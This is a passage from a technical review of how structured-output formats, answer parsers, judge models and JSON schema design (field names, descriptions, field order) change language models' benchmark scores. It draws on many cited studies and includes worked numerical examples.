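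Lee and colleagues also scored leniently, and enforcement raised the share of valid outputs in their tests from 55.7% to 92.2%. If valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be right, a strict score would have risen from about 32% to 51%, making the decoder effect a gain of 19 points. Neither rule is wrong, since lenient scoring measures the effect on the model's problem-solving and strict scoring measures what a program receives.

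Notation may also have lowered the maths scores. Reddy and colleagues checked how often a correct draft led to a correct final answer, and for four models the rate was only 73% to 84%, which is low for copying a finished answer into a field. Competition maths uses LaTeX, which is full of backslashes, and JSON gives backslashes a special meaning, so the model may have miswritten some answers and the scorer may have failed to recognise other correct ones. Lee and colleagues had this scoring problem on the same kind of questions and switched to a judge model to reduce it.

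Three studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and the disagreement between them remains unexplained. Geng and colleagues measured 80.1% without enforcement and between 81 and 84% with it, using a reasoning field and worked examples. Reddy and colleagues measured 80.9% with enforcement and a field for the steps. Verma measured 80.5% without enforcement and 55.2% with it. Because the model lost 25 points in one study and gained a few in another, the cause is more likely to be something in Verma's set-up than a general weakness in the model. The schema may have had no room for reasoning or put the answer field first, or responses may have run into the token limit. Verma's book does not print the prompts or the schema, so nobody can yet tell which.

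### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would run the same models under five conditions: freeform text, a detailed prose prompt without a format, JSON requested, JSON requested with retries until the output is valid, and JSON enforced by the decoder. Retrying until the output is valid samples from exactly the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding targets, so that condition shows what a perfect version of the method would achieve. The test would repeat the JSON conditions with an answer-only schema and with one that puts a reasoning field first, and score every output both leniently and strictly. The token limit would have to be high enough that almost no answer reached it.

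Each explanation then makes a different prediction.

| Cause of the loss | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| The request | Requested JSON scores below detailed prose, and enforcement lowers the lenient score no further |
| No room to reason | The loss is large with the answer-only schema and vanishes with the reasoning field |
| Distortion from masking | With the reasoning field, retries until valid beat enforcement |
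| Scoring | Enforcement lowers the lenient score but not the strict one |

The test also needs many more questions than these studies used. If enforcement changes whether an answer is right on a fifth of the questions, making some right and others wrong, the difference between the two scores on 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points. That is too large to detect a decoder effect of 1.6 points from one model's result. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 6,000 questions per model. The 25-point effect could be detected with 100.

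The choice of models matters as much. The largest decoder effects appear in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, model families released in 2024, and no study has measured both prompt and decoder effects on an open model with more than 32 billion parameters. A test meant to guide developers in late 2026 should include large current models, with hidden reasoning both on and off. It should also keep Llama-3.1-8B to explain that model's earlier results.

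## How reading the answer changes the score

Strict and lenient scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a format helps or hurts, because they reflect different views of what it means when the parser can't read an answer.

Strict scoring marks an answer wrong if the parser can't read it, because software couldn't use it either. Lenient scoring treats an unreadable answer as a measurement error, because the model may have solved the problem but written the result in a form that the parser's author didn't foresee. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) defend lenient scoring for general benchmarks. They consider following a format an important skill but argue that it shouldn't affect a score for knowledge, mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension.

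Strict scoring shows how many answers a program could use only if the test's parser accepts exactly what that program accepts.

### The same answers, three scores

Besides rerunning the tests with new prompts, Kurt showed how much the parser matters by scoring the same recorded answers in three ways. The answers were Llama 3 8B's on Last Letter, taken from the records of Tam and colleagues. The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by "The final answer is" and the answer. It included one worked example, so the test was not zero-shot.

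| Parser | Share of answers counted as right |
|---|---|
| A strict pattern: "answer is", then four letters in a row | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, the parser Tam and colleagues used | 0.57 |
| A broader set of patterns | 0.61 |

The test has 150 questions, so the gap between the two sets of patterns is about 39 answers. The strict pattern missed "The answer is e-S-S-E", "The answer is AAA R", "The final answer is: YOOI" and an answer in quotation marks, "reye". Most people would accept all four. A program could easily strip a colon or quotation marks, but one that looks for four letters in a row would miss the first two answers.

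Kurt wrote the extra patterns after reading the answers the strict pattern had missed. They cover every missed case in this file, but another model may break the format in other ways. Kurt concedes that a few of the accepted answers are disputable. Claude 3 Haiku and the broader patterns differ by about six answers. Kurt published no hand-checked labels for them, so it isn't clear whether Haiku missed right answers or the patterns accepted doubtful ones.

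The worked example caused part of the problem because it had two names while every question had four. After Kurt corrected this in the reruns, the strict and broader patterns gave scores within about a point of each other.

### MMLU in 2023

A multiple-choice test would seem to leave little room for disagreement about what the model answered. But in 2023 the same models got different scores on MMLU, whose questions have four options each, depending on which software ran it. Users noticed the problem when a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, gave Meta's LLaMA models lower scores than Meta had published. Three programs were in common use:

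- The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the highest.
- EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter and the text of the option.
- HELM, a harness from Stanford University, read the text the model generated and expected the right letter.

An example with invented numbers shows how these methods can disagree. A question asks why the museum moved the lecture. Option A is "Illness", and the correct option, B, is "A double booking of the lecture hall". The model's most likely next token is "The", with probability 0.40, followed by B with 0.25 and A with 0.20.

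1. Comparing letters gives B, which is right.
2. Comparing whole answers also counts how likely the model is to copy out the option. Suppose it would do this exactly with probability 0.9 after A but only 0.6 after B, because a longer text offers more chances to deviate. Option A then gets 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and option B gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the answer is A, which is wrong.
3. Reading generated text finds "The". The model may have been about to write "The answer is B", but a program that expects a letter immediately marks it wrong.

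Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters works like constrained decoding with four allowed tokens. Every question gets an answer, so a model with no knowledge of the subject scores about 25%. A model that generates text can score lower, because it can write something that isn't an option. As Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues point out, testers now usually evaluate instruction-tuned models zero-shot on generated text. This makes the scores very sensitive to how the models format their answers.

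### Parsing errors and matching errors

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this sensitivity on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. They prompted each model zero-shot to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program extracted the answer by pattern matching and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers then compared the resulting scores with judgments from a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to which they gave the question, the response and the reference answer.

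The program could fail to find the answer (a parsing error) or find a correct answer but mark it wrong (a matching error). The table shows the difference in points between the program's score and the large model's.

| Model | Type of task | Total difference | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | Maths | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
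| Llama-3 1B | Questions about a passage | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |

Larger models generally broke the format less often, but Llama-3 70B was an exception. The program could not read more than 60% of its maths answers. This lowered its score by 29 points, so up to about half of those answers were correct. The program's errors also changed the models' ranking. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places out of 36 on multiple choice, and Llama-3 70B fell 13 on maths.

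A high parse rate doesn't prove that a parser works. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on the passage questions and still lost 28.7 points, because its answers were wordier than the references. Using a trained judge model only when the parser found no answer raised the share of correct verdicts on the passage questions from 73.0% to 75.2%, while using the judge for every answer raised it to 89.2%. Most of the errors were therefore in answers that the parser had extracted.

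### A gain that came from the parser

A difference in parse rate between two conditions can look like a change in ability. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested whether models could answer more cheaply in a clipped style without articles or prepositions. On the science and maths questions of MMLU, the small open model Gemma-4-E4B scored 36.5% when told to reason in full sentences and 71.9% in the clipped style.

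Most of that 35-point gain came from the parser. It found an answer in 49% of the full-sentence responses and 88% of the clipped ones, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Dividing each score by its parse rate gives the accuracy on parsed responses, about 74% for full sentences and 82% for clipped ones. If the unparsed responses were about as accurate as the parsed ones, the real gain was about 8 points.

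Adeyemi and colleagues attribute the change to shorter outputs being easier to parse. The 400-token limit on full-sentence responses may also have contributed, since a long solution might have reached it before the line with the answer.

Stronger models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 80.4% to 92.7% on the same questions, but the parser had read only 85.4% of its full-sentence responses, and about 94% of those were right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one prompt asked for an accurate and complete answer without specifying a format. The parser could read only 3.7% of Sonnet's responses to that prompt, so the score could not have exceeded 3.7% even if every answer was correct.

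The parser read fewer than 95% of the answers in 45 of the study's 80 baseline runs. The researchers therefore report a gain from the clipped style only when the parser read at least 95% of the baseline answers. This filter is sensible, but it can still let through a false gain of up to five points, and it doesn't cover false losses.

### Numbers in other languages

A parser can also misread a number in a response. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten translations. A commonly used parser for this test deletes all commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and takes the last number after a word such as "Answer". Models answering in French sometimes write two thousand as "2.000", which the parser reads as 2. If a model writes a price of 18 as "18,00", the parser returns 1800.

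The researchers wrote a more flexible parser and separately corrected mistakes in the questions, such as a German translation that was missing the word "not". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and language | Old parser | New parser | New parser and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
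| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |

GPT-5 at first scored 17.6 points lower on maths in French than in English. With both corrections, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. It also seemed to trail DeepSeek V3 by 11 points in French, but the new parser alone cut that gap to about one point. Gemma scored low in Bengali mostly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the old parser didn't convert.

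Peter and colleagues' parser drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, which is safe on MGSM because every answer is a whole number. They don't claim that the parser would work on other tests.

A number can still be misread when the prompt asks for JSON. In a JSON number, a full stop can only be a decimal point, so if a model writes two thousand as 2.000 in a number field, the object is valid but the program reads the value as 2.

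### A new scorer for competition maths

The same kind of error can make structured formats seem to lower scores more than they do. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues first scored the 500 competition maths problems with a program that extracted each answer and used algebra software to compare it with the reference. Extraction rarely failed on freeform answers but often failed on structured ones. When the researchers read the failures, they found that the program had rejected correct answers, such as "10%" for 10, "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" for "3,5,7", and 864 where the reference included square inches.

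A separate parser for each format might have been more lenient towards some formats than others, so GPT-5.4 nano checked whether each response was mathematically equivalent to its reference. The average loss from structure on these problems fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the original scorer.

Lee and colleagues also report how often the two scorers agreed on about 5,000 answers per format. The answers came from all ten models, without enforcement. The scores and losses below are calculated from those counts.

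| Format | Score, program (%) | Score, judge (%) | Loss, program (points) | Loss, judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 80.3 | 83.5 | – | – |
| JSON | 74.4 | 78.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| XML | 74.8 | 79.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Markdown | 71.9 | 82.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| LaTeX | 73.9 | 79.6 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Markdown lowered scores the most of any format when the program graded the answers, but the least when the judge did. Developers who chose a format by the program's scores would have avoided Markdown for no good reason. Almost all of the program's mistakes were rejections of correct answers. The judge accepted 1,436 answers that the program had rejected, and rejected 27 that the program had accepted. One of those 27 responses mentioned the correct value, −2, but ended with 1.

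Scoring does not explain all of the remaining losses, because the open models also lost accuracy on average on the science questions and logic puzzles, where the answer is a single letter and no judge was involved.

### What testers do with unreadable answers

Published tests use five different rules:

- **Count it as wrong.** Adeyemi and colleagues do this, and so do Singh and colleagues in their extraction benchmark.
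- **Drop it.** Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, asked models to choose settings for an electricity grid. They scored only the outputs that parsed and reported the share of valid responses separately.
- **Run the question again.** Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, rerun a question when the response breaks the schema.
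- **Repair it.** The tool-calling benchmark CallNavi does this with a second model.
- **Prevent it.** Constrained decoding does this.

Suppose a test has 300 claims, and a model must label each one true, false or undecidable. The parser can read 240 of the answers, and 180 of those are right. It can't read the other 60. Those answers are for harder claims, which the model gets right half the time when its label is readable.

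| Rule | Right answers / answers counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 180/300 | 60% |
| Drop | 180/240 | 75% |
| Rerun until readable | 210/300 | 70% |
| Repair 50 of the 60, half of them right | 205/300 | 68% |
| Constrain, with the model as accurate as in the reruns | 210/300 | 70% |
| Constrain, with the model guessing on the 60 | 200/300 | 67% |

The same model's score varies by 15 points across the rows. Dropping unreadable answers gives the highest score because it removes the hardest claims. If a tester publishes the parse rate and the strict score, readers can work out the range of scores possible with a parser that read every answer. For this model, the score would be at least 60%, and at most 80% if all 60 unreadable answers were right.

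Dropping unreadable responses still makes sense in some tests. Bernier and colleagues use the squared error between the model's numbers and the best solution as one measure, and a response without readable numbers has no natural squared error. Their separate figures also showed that extra training improved the format of the answers without making the grid settings more workable, which a combined score could have hidden.

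CLAIMDB tests whether models can query large databases to label claims as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. Some of the 30 models ran with a guarantee that the label would be one of the three. The others ran through software that requested the right format but did not guarantee it, so they could lose credit for a correct but badly formatted verdict. Theologitis and colleagues consider this unfair because they want to measure reasoning over data. When a model without the guarantee gave a badly formatted answer, they reran the question. Only a small fraction of cases needed this, usually once or twice.

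The guarantee of a valid label also means that a model can score about 33% by guessing, because the test's roughly 1,000 claims are divided equally among three labels. A model that guesses but produces an unreadable label half the time scores about 17%. Qwen3 1.7B scored 36.6%, close to the result of guessing. It correctly labelled 98% of the claims that lacked enough information, but only about 5% of the others. GPT-5 mini, the best model, scored 82.7% with access to the databases and 36.7% without it.

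A tester can correct for guessing by subtracting one third from the score and dividing the result by two thirds. On that scale, GPT-5 mini's 82.7% becomes 74% and Qwen3 1.7B's 36.6% becomes 5%.

CLAIMDB also fails a model on any claim for which it makes more than 20 database queries. GPT-4o mini's published precision and recall imply that it returned a label for only about 63% of the claims, probably because of this limit. About 71% of those labels were right, but its reported accuracy across all claims is 44.5%.

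### When the parser is a model

A model used as a parser or judge makes its own mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often various judges agreed with their labels on whether an answer was right. On a sample checked by 11 people, the labels matched human judgment 97.5% of the time. The table gives each judge's agreement with the labels in per cent.

| Judge | MMLU | GSM8K | Competition maths | SQuAD |
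|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and matching rules | 88.1 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 57.4 | 26.7 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.6 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 81.1 |
| The researchers' trained judge | 98.5 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 89.3 |

The two weakest judges, including JudgeLM, a model built for judging, did worse than simple rules on all four tests. The trained judge, a small model of 210 million parameters, has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labels produced by the same large model. Among ordinary models, accuracy stopped improving at around 10 billion parameters, and letting the judge reason before its verdict didn't help.

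A judge can also have a high agreement rate without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the hard 2024 AIME problems, three sizes of JudgeLM and two versions of another judge all had agreement rates of about 80%. The most likely explanation is that they rejected nearly every answer, since about 80% of the answers were wrong.

When comparing formats, differences in the judge's error rate between formats matter more than its average error rate. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right in both freeform text and JSON, but the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the right freeform answers and 8% of the right JSON answers. The measured scores are 78.4% and 73.6%, so JSON seems to lower accuracy by 4.8 points even though it has no effect. This false loss is as large as the JSON loss that remained after Lee and colleagues changed their scorer. A tester can check for uneven errors by having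 people label a sample of answers in each format.

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. For this reason, Theologitis and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to write the claims in CLAIMDB, kept OpenAI's models off the panel that checked them. In *The Format Tax*, the maths judge, GPT-5.4 nano, was also one of the models under test. Lee and colleagues argue that comparing two expressions is a different task from solving the problem, and this argument is reasonable when a reference answer is available.

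When a language model acts as the judge, its verdict has to be parsed too. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models to return their verdicts as a JSON object with two fields. They kept only the 30 models that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble with the format, leaving out closing brackets and adding spaces to field names. Biskupski and Kleber didn't want to exclude such a strong model so early, so they changed their parser to accept these errors.

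## How the wording of the output schema changes results

Renaming a field in the output schema can change the values a language model gives, because the model reads the schema before it answers and writes the field names as part of its answer. The wording of a field name is arbitrary for a validator. Similarly, if the museum's developer renames "day" to "new_day" and updates the calendar program to match, the program handles any given value the same way as before.

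In a JSON object, a field's name comes before its value, so the name is part of the model's context when it generates the value. Constrained decoding makes the model output the required name even if it would never have generated that name otherwise.

In the earlier invented example, the model gave 0.6 to Tuesday and 0.4 to Thursday after writing "day". After writing "new_day", it might give them 0.1 and 0.9, because Thursday fits that name better. Both schemas allow the same seven days, so the mask does not cause the change.

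Field descriptions never appear in the output, and the constrained-decoding mask does not depend on them, so they can affect the model only as text in its prompt. Field order determines what the model writes before the answer.

### Field names

The name of a schema field can lead a model to report a wrong answer after solving the problem correctly. *Bad Schemas could break your LLM Structured Outputs* (2024), a post from the makers of the data extraction library Instructor, describes a schema for GSM8K with fields for reasoning, calculations, candidate answers and the final answer. Accuracy was 4.5% when the last two fields were named "potential_final_choices" and "final_choice", and 95% when they were named "potential_final_answers" and "answer". In one printed output, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 100, listed the candidates 60, 100, 80 and 120, and wrote 2 in "final_choice".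 It had taken the name to mean the position of the right option, and the scorer compared 2 with 100. The size of the effect is doubtful, because another table in the same post gives 95% for a schema with the first pair of names when the model used tool calls.

Le ran a more controlled experiment, in which the JSON object had a reasoning field and an answer field. The reasoning field was named either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The schema reaches the model by two routes, through the prompt that shows it and through the decoder that enforces it, so Le could put the instruction in four places:

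- **Nowhere:** the prompt and the decoder both use "steps".
- **Field name only:** the prompt shows "steps", but the decoder makes the model write the long sentence.
- **Prompt only:** the prompt shows the long sentence, but the decoder makes the model write "steps".
- **Both:** the prompt and the decoder both use the long sentence.

The evaluation used seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, at temperature 0 and with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent and the interaction in points.

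| Model | Nowhere | Field name only | Prompt only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 | +17.1 |
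| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | +3.8 |

Changing only the enforced name raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81.27% to 89.08% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.50% to 48.45%. The effect was statistically significant for all seven models and positive for five.

The interaction measures whether the two routes simply add up:

interaction = both − prompt only − field name only + nowhere

For Llama-3.2-3B, the name alone lowered the score by 12 points and the prompt alone raised it by 3, so if the effects simply added, using both would have lowered it by about 9. Using both raised it by 8 instead, which is an interaction of 17 points. A negative interaction means that the second copy of the instruction was partly redundant or interfered with the first, as with Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower with both copies than with neither.

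In the field-name-only condition, the prompt specifies a different field name from the one the decoder enforces. This mismatch may have hurt Llama-3.2-3B more than the sentence itself did, since its score rose when the sentence was in both the prompt and the decoder's schema. Most developers give the prompt and the decoder the same schema, so the practical comparison is between putting the sentence in neither and putting it in both. Putting it in both raised the scores of six of the seven models by 3 to 14 points and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 2.

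The name's effect also depends on the sampling settings. Le repeated the experiment three times at temperature 0.8. The effects on Qwen2.5-7B (+7.9) and Llama-3.2-3B (−13.6) barely changed, but the DeepSeek model went from gaining 6.4 points to losing 13.4. The positive interactions for the two other Llama models also disappeared, so the difference between Llama and Qwen in the table probably doesn't hold across the two model families.

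The evidence from Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, is weaker. On GSM8K, 19 of the 21 effects Le calculated (name, prompt and interaction for seven models) had confidence intervals that excluded zero. On Math500, only 4 of 21 did, and chance alone would produce about one. Math500's intervals are roughly 1.6 times as wide because GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, and most of the effects on Math500 were also smaller. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +6.2. The only two clear effects of the name were losses, of 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

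Le also proves a condition under which a helpful name remains helpful once the decoder applies a mask. Let T₁ and T₀ be the projection taxes on the text that follows the instructive name and the neutral one, where the tax is Reddy and colleagues' measure of how much a mask distorts the model's distribution. A mask can change expected accuracy by at most √(T/2), so the name still helps if

$$\text{gain without a mask} > \sqrt{T_1/2} + \sqrt{T_0/2}$$

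This condition is hard to meet. If a name adds 8 points without a mask and the two taxes are equal, each tax must be below 0.0032, so the mask can remove only about 0.3% of the probability over the whole field. Le didn't measure the taxes or run the models without a constraint, so the proof can't explain why some models gained and others lost.

A twelve-word sentence is also an unusual field name. Instructor's post reports results for more ordinary names, using GPT-4o-mini on 200 GSM8K questions. In JSON mode, the model scored 92% with the fields "chain_of_thought" and "answer", but 65% with "assumptions", "logic_flow" and "answer". The second schema also splits the reasoning into two fields, so the names may not explain the whole gap.

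### Descriptions

A field's description can hold a definition, a condition or a rule. Picco, Fuchs and Martinez Galindo (2024), in *Description Boosting for Zero-Shot Entity and Relation Classification*, found that even a minor change to a category's description could move a zero-shot classifier's boundary between categories. Adding descriptions often helps. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), models extracted entities and their relations more accurately when the prompt defined each type instead of only naming it.

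Developers also have to decide whether to put such definitions in the schema or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) describes a classifier that kept misusing one category. Rewriting the category's definition in the schema didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did.

Lin's experiment used 48 short workplace messages in four equal categories: a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion alone, and a reason that only implies its conclusion. The labels were invented words (tomil, varek, selmo and drava), so a model could not guess a category's meaning from its name. Without definitions, most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, but in the run Lin examined it used only two of the four labels,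 which happened to suit these messages.

Lin tested ten configurations of six models and ran each condition five times. In the conflict condition, the system prompt had the right definitions, but the schema gave each label another label's definition. The last column of the table gives the results with the definitions in the schema and a required reasoning field before the label. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

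| Model and reasoning setting | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Conflict | Schema plus reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5, none | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
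| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, none | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 97.9 | 98.8 | 94.2 | – |

For eight of the ten configurations, the placement of consistent definitions made almost no difference. The other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, scored 11 to 13 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt, a gap of about six messages out of 48. Lin relies on the small variation between repeated runs, but repeating the same 48 messages does not show whether the gap would hold for other messages.

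The notation of the definitions may matter more than their location. In a control test, Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrapped them in a block of JSON. GPT-5.4's score fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, about what it had scored with the definitions in the schema, and GPT-4.1's fell from 89.6% to 82.9%. These figures suggest that JSON notation could account for all of the effect of moving the definitions into the schema for GPT-5.4 and about half of it for GPT-4.1, although Lin calls such formatting effects minor.

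The conflict test gives the clearest evidence that models treat descriptions as instructions. Guessing would score 25%, and following the wrong definitions perfectly would score 0%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7%, so it must have been following the schema instead of its system prompt. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73% without reasoning and 76% with it, even though it had made no mistakes with the definitions in either the system prompt or the schema. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which had made less use of definitions in the schema, were barely affected by the wrong ones.

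These losses are too large to be explained by the small size of the test, but Lin tested an extreme conflict, with four descriptions swapped. In practice, a schema is more likely to contain one outdated description. For example, the developer of the museum's program might change the prompt to ask for the student price but leave the description of "price_eur" as "Full ticket price in euros". Lin recommends keeping one master copy of each definition and generating both the prompt and the schema from it.

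The reasoning field raised scores by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations that had room to improve. It helped Sonnet 4.6 even with the model's own reasoning set to medium, which alone had not raised the score. Lin tested the field only with the definitions in the schema, so it isn't clear whether it would help as much with the definitions in the system prompt.

These results all come from one classification task with a single field. Lin also ran tests with several fields and found no reliable effect of placement in either direction. Many of the other tasks were too easy to show a difference, because the models already knew what the categories meant. For most extraction with familiar field names, the placement of definitions therefore probably affects the strong models of late 2026 less than whether the definitions agree.

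### Field order

JSON treats an object's fields as unordered, so a program gets the same data whether "answer" or "reasoning" comes first. But the order affects the model's results, as Tam and colleagues saw when GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answers first in JSON mode. Dhaval Singh tested this directly in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output* by reversing the two fields in Castillo's code. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

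| Task and model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 31.8 |
| Last Letter, GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 2.7 |
| Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 14.2 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 95.8 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 31.8% when the answer came before the reasoning, and worked examples in the same order raised this only to 34.8%. In Instructor's tests, an object with no reasoning field scored 33% on GSM8K. Placing a reasoning field after the answer therefore gives about the same score as leaving it out.

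The loss is smaller on some problems. In Castillo's *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, GPT-4o scored 46.7% on LiveBench reasoning questions when the reasoning came first and 33.3% when the answer came first. The two confidence intervals overlap, but the difference was significant (p < 0.01) in a paired test, which compares the two orders question by question.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing from left to right is the cause. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, usually starting with the tokens they give the highest probability. For each problem, the models had to find a few numbers in a long passage and use them in a formula. The prompts asked for plain-text headings instead of JSON.

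When the answer had to come first, Qwen fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, while LLaDA fell from 69.0% to 57.3%. LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 steps when the formula was a simple sum, but after about 63 when it involved multiplication, so it was often working on the rest of the text first. When the researchers forced LLaDA to fill in its blanks from left to right, its loss grew from 12 points to 17. These results support the explanation that the loss comes from having to commit to an answer early. If it came only from how unusual it is to ask for the answer first, LLaDA should have lost about as much as Qwen. However, the two models differ in other ways, and a third model, adapted from a left-to-right model, lost more than LLaDA.

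The order of the reasoning and answer fields matters much less when the answer needs no written steps. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, a post, tested four OpenAI models on naming the style of a painting. GPT-4.1 scored 52.3% with the answer first and 50.4% with the reasoning first, and the other three models' scores also differed by less than two points between the two orders. In a harder version with an added letter-counting step, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with the reasoning first, but all the scores were too low to conclude much from.

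Putting the reasoning first can also make answers harder to parse. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), zero-shot models that gave an explanation before answering questions about images produced more parsing errors than models that answered first. Qwen-VL, for example, often wrapped its JSON in a code block or wrote that none of the options fit.

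The service, rather than the developer, may determine the order of the fields. According to a forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, OpenAI documents that its outputs keep the schema's order, while Google documented that Gemini sorted fields alphabetically by default. Since "answer" comes before "reasoning" alphabetically, a schema that lists reasoning first could produce reasoning first on OpenAI's service and the answer first on Gemini. Users in another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, worked around the sorting with names like "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories". One reported that alphabetical order had ruined the output of a prompt that worked with OpenAI's models. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced better adherence to the schema's order, so comparisons of Gemini with other models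 from before November 2025 may contain errors caused by the different field order.

### Equivalent schemas and zero-shot scores

Two schemas are equivalent when they accept exactly the same objects. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a tool from IBM for rewording test inputs, lists six rewrites that keep a JSON Schema equivalent. They include reordering the fields, reordering a list of allowed values, and adding a constraint that excludes nothing, such as a minimum length of zero. Tran didn't measure how these rewrites affect accuracy, but the evidence above shows that reordering the fields can affect it. A mask like the one described earlier allows every valid next token at once, so the order of a list of allowed values could affect the model only through the text of its prompt. Tran instead suggests that the decoder explores the options in order and may favour some of them.

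Schemas with different field names accept different objects, but they are loosely equivalent if a short program can convert one object into the other. Le compares schemas that are equivalent in this sense and finds that changing the field name changes the ranking of models. Qwen2.5-3B beats the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 12 points when the prompt and decoder both use the neutral name, but loses by almost 4 points when both use the instructive name. Two zero-shot benchmarks with the same questions and the same two-field structure could therefore rank the two models differently.

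A language model can also tune the schema. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Amazon in which a model repeatedly revises a schema in response to errors on synthetic examples. A program then converts the output back to the original format. With the rest of the extraction software unchanged, the new schemas raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 24.5% to 31.4% on web pages and from 92.3% to 93.1% on dialogues. All five models tested improved on all three datasets. These aren't zero-shot scores, because the prompts contained worked examples. More than half of the edits changed the schema's structure rather than its wording.

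The synthetic examples were based on labelled ones, so a schema tuned this way uses labelled data, as a tuned prompt does. Readers cannot check for this unless the tester publishes the schema.

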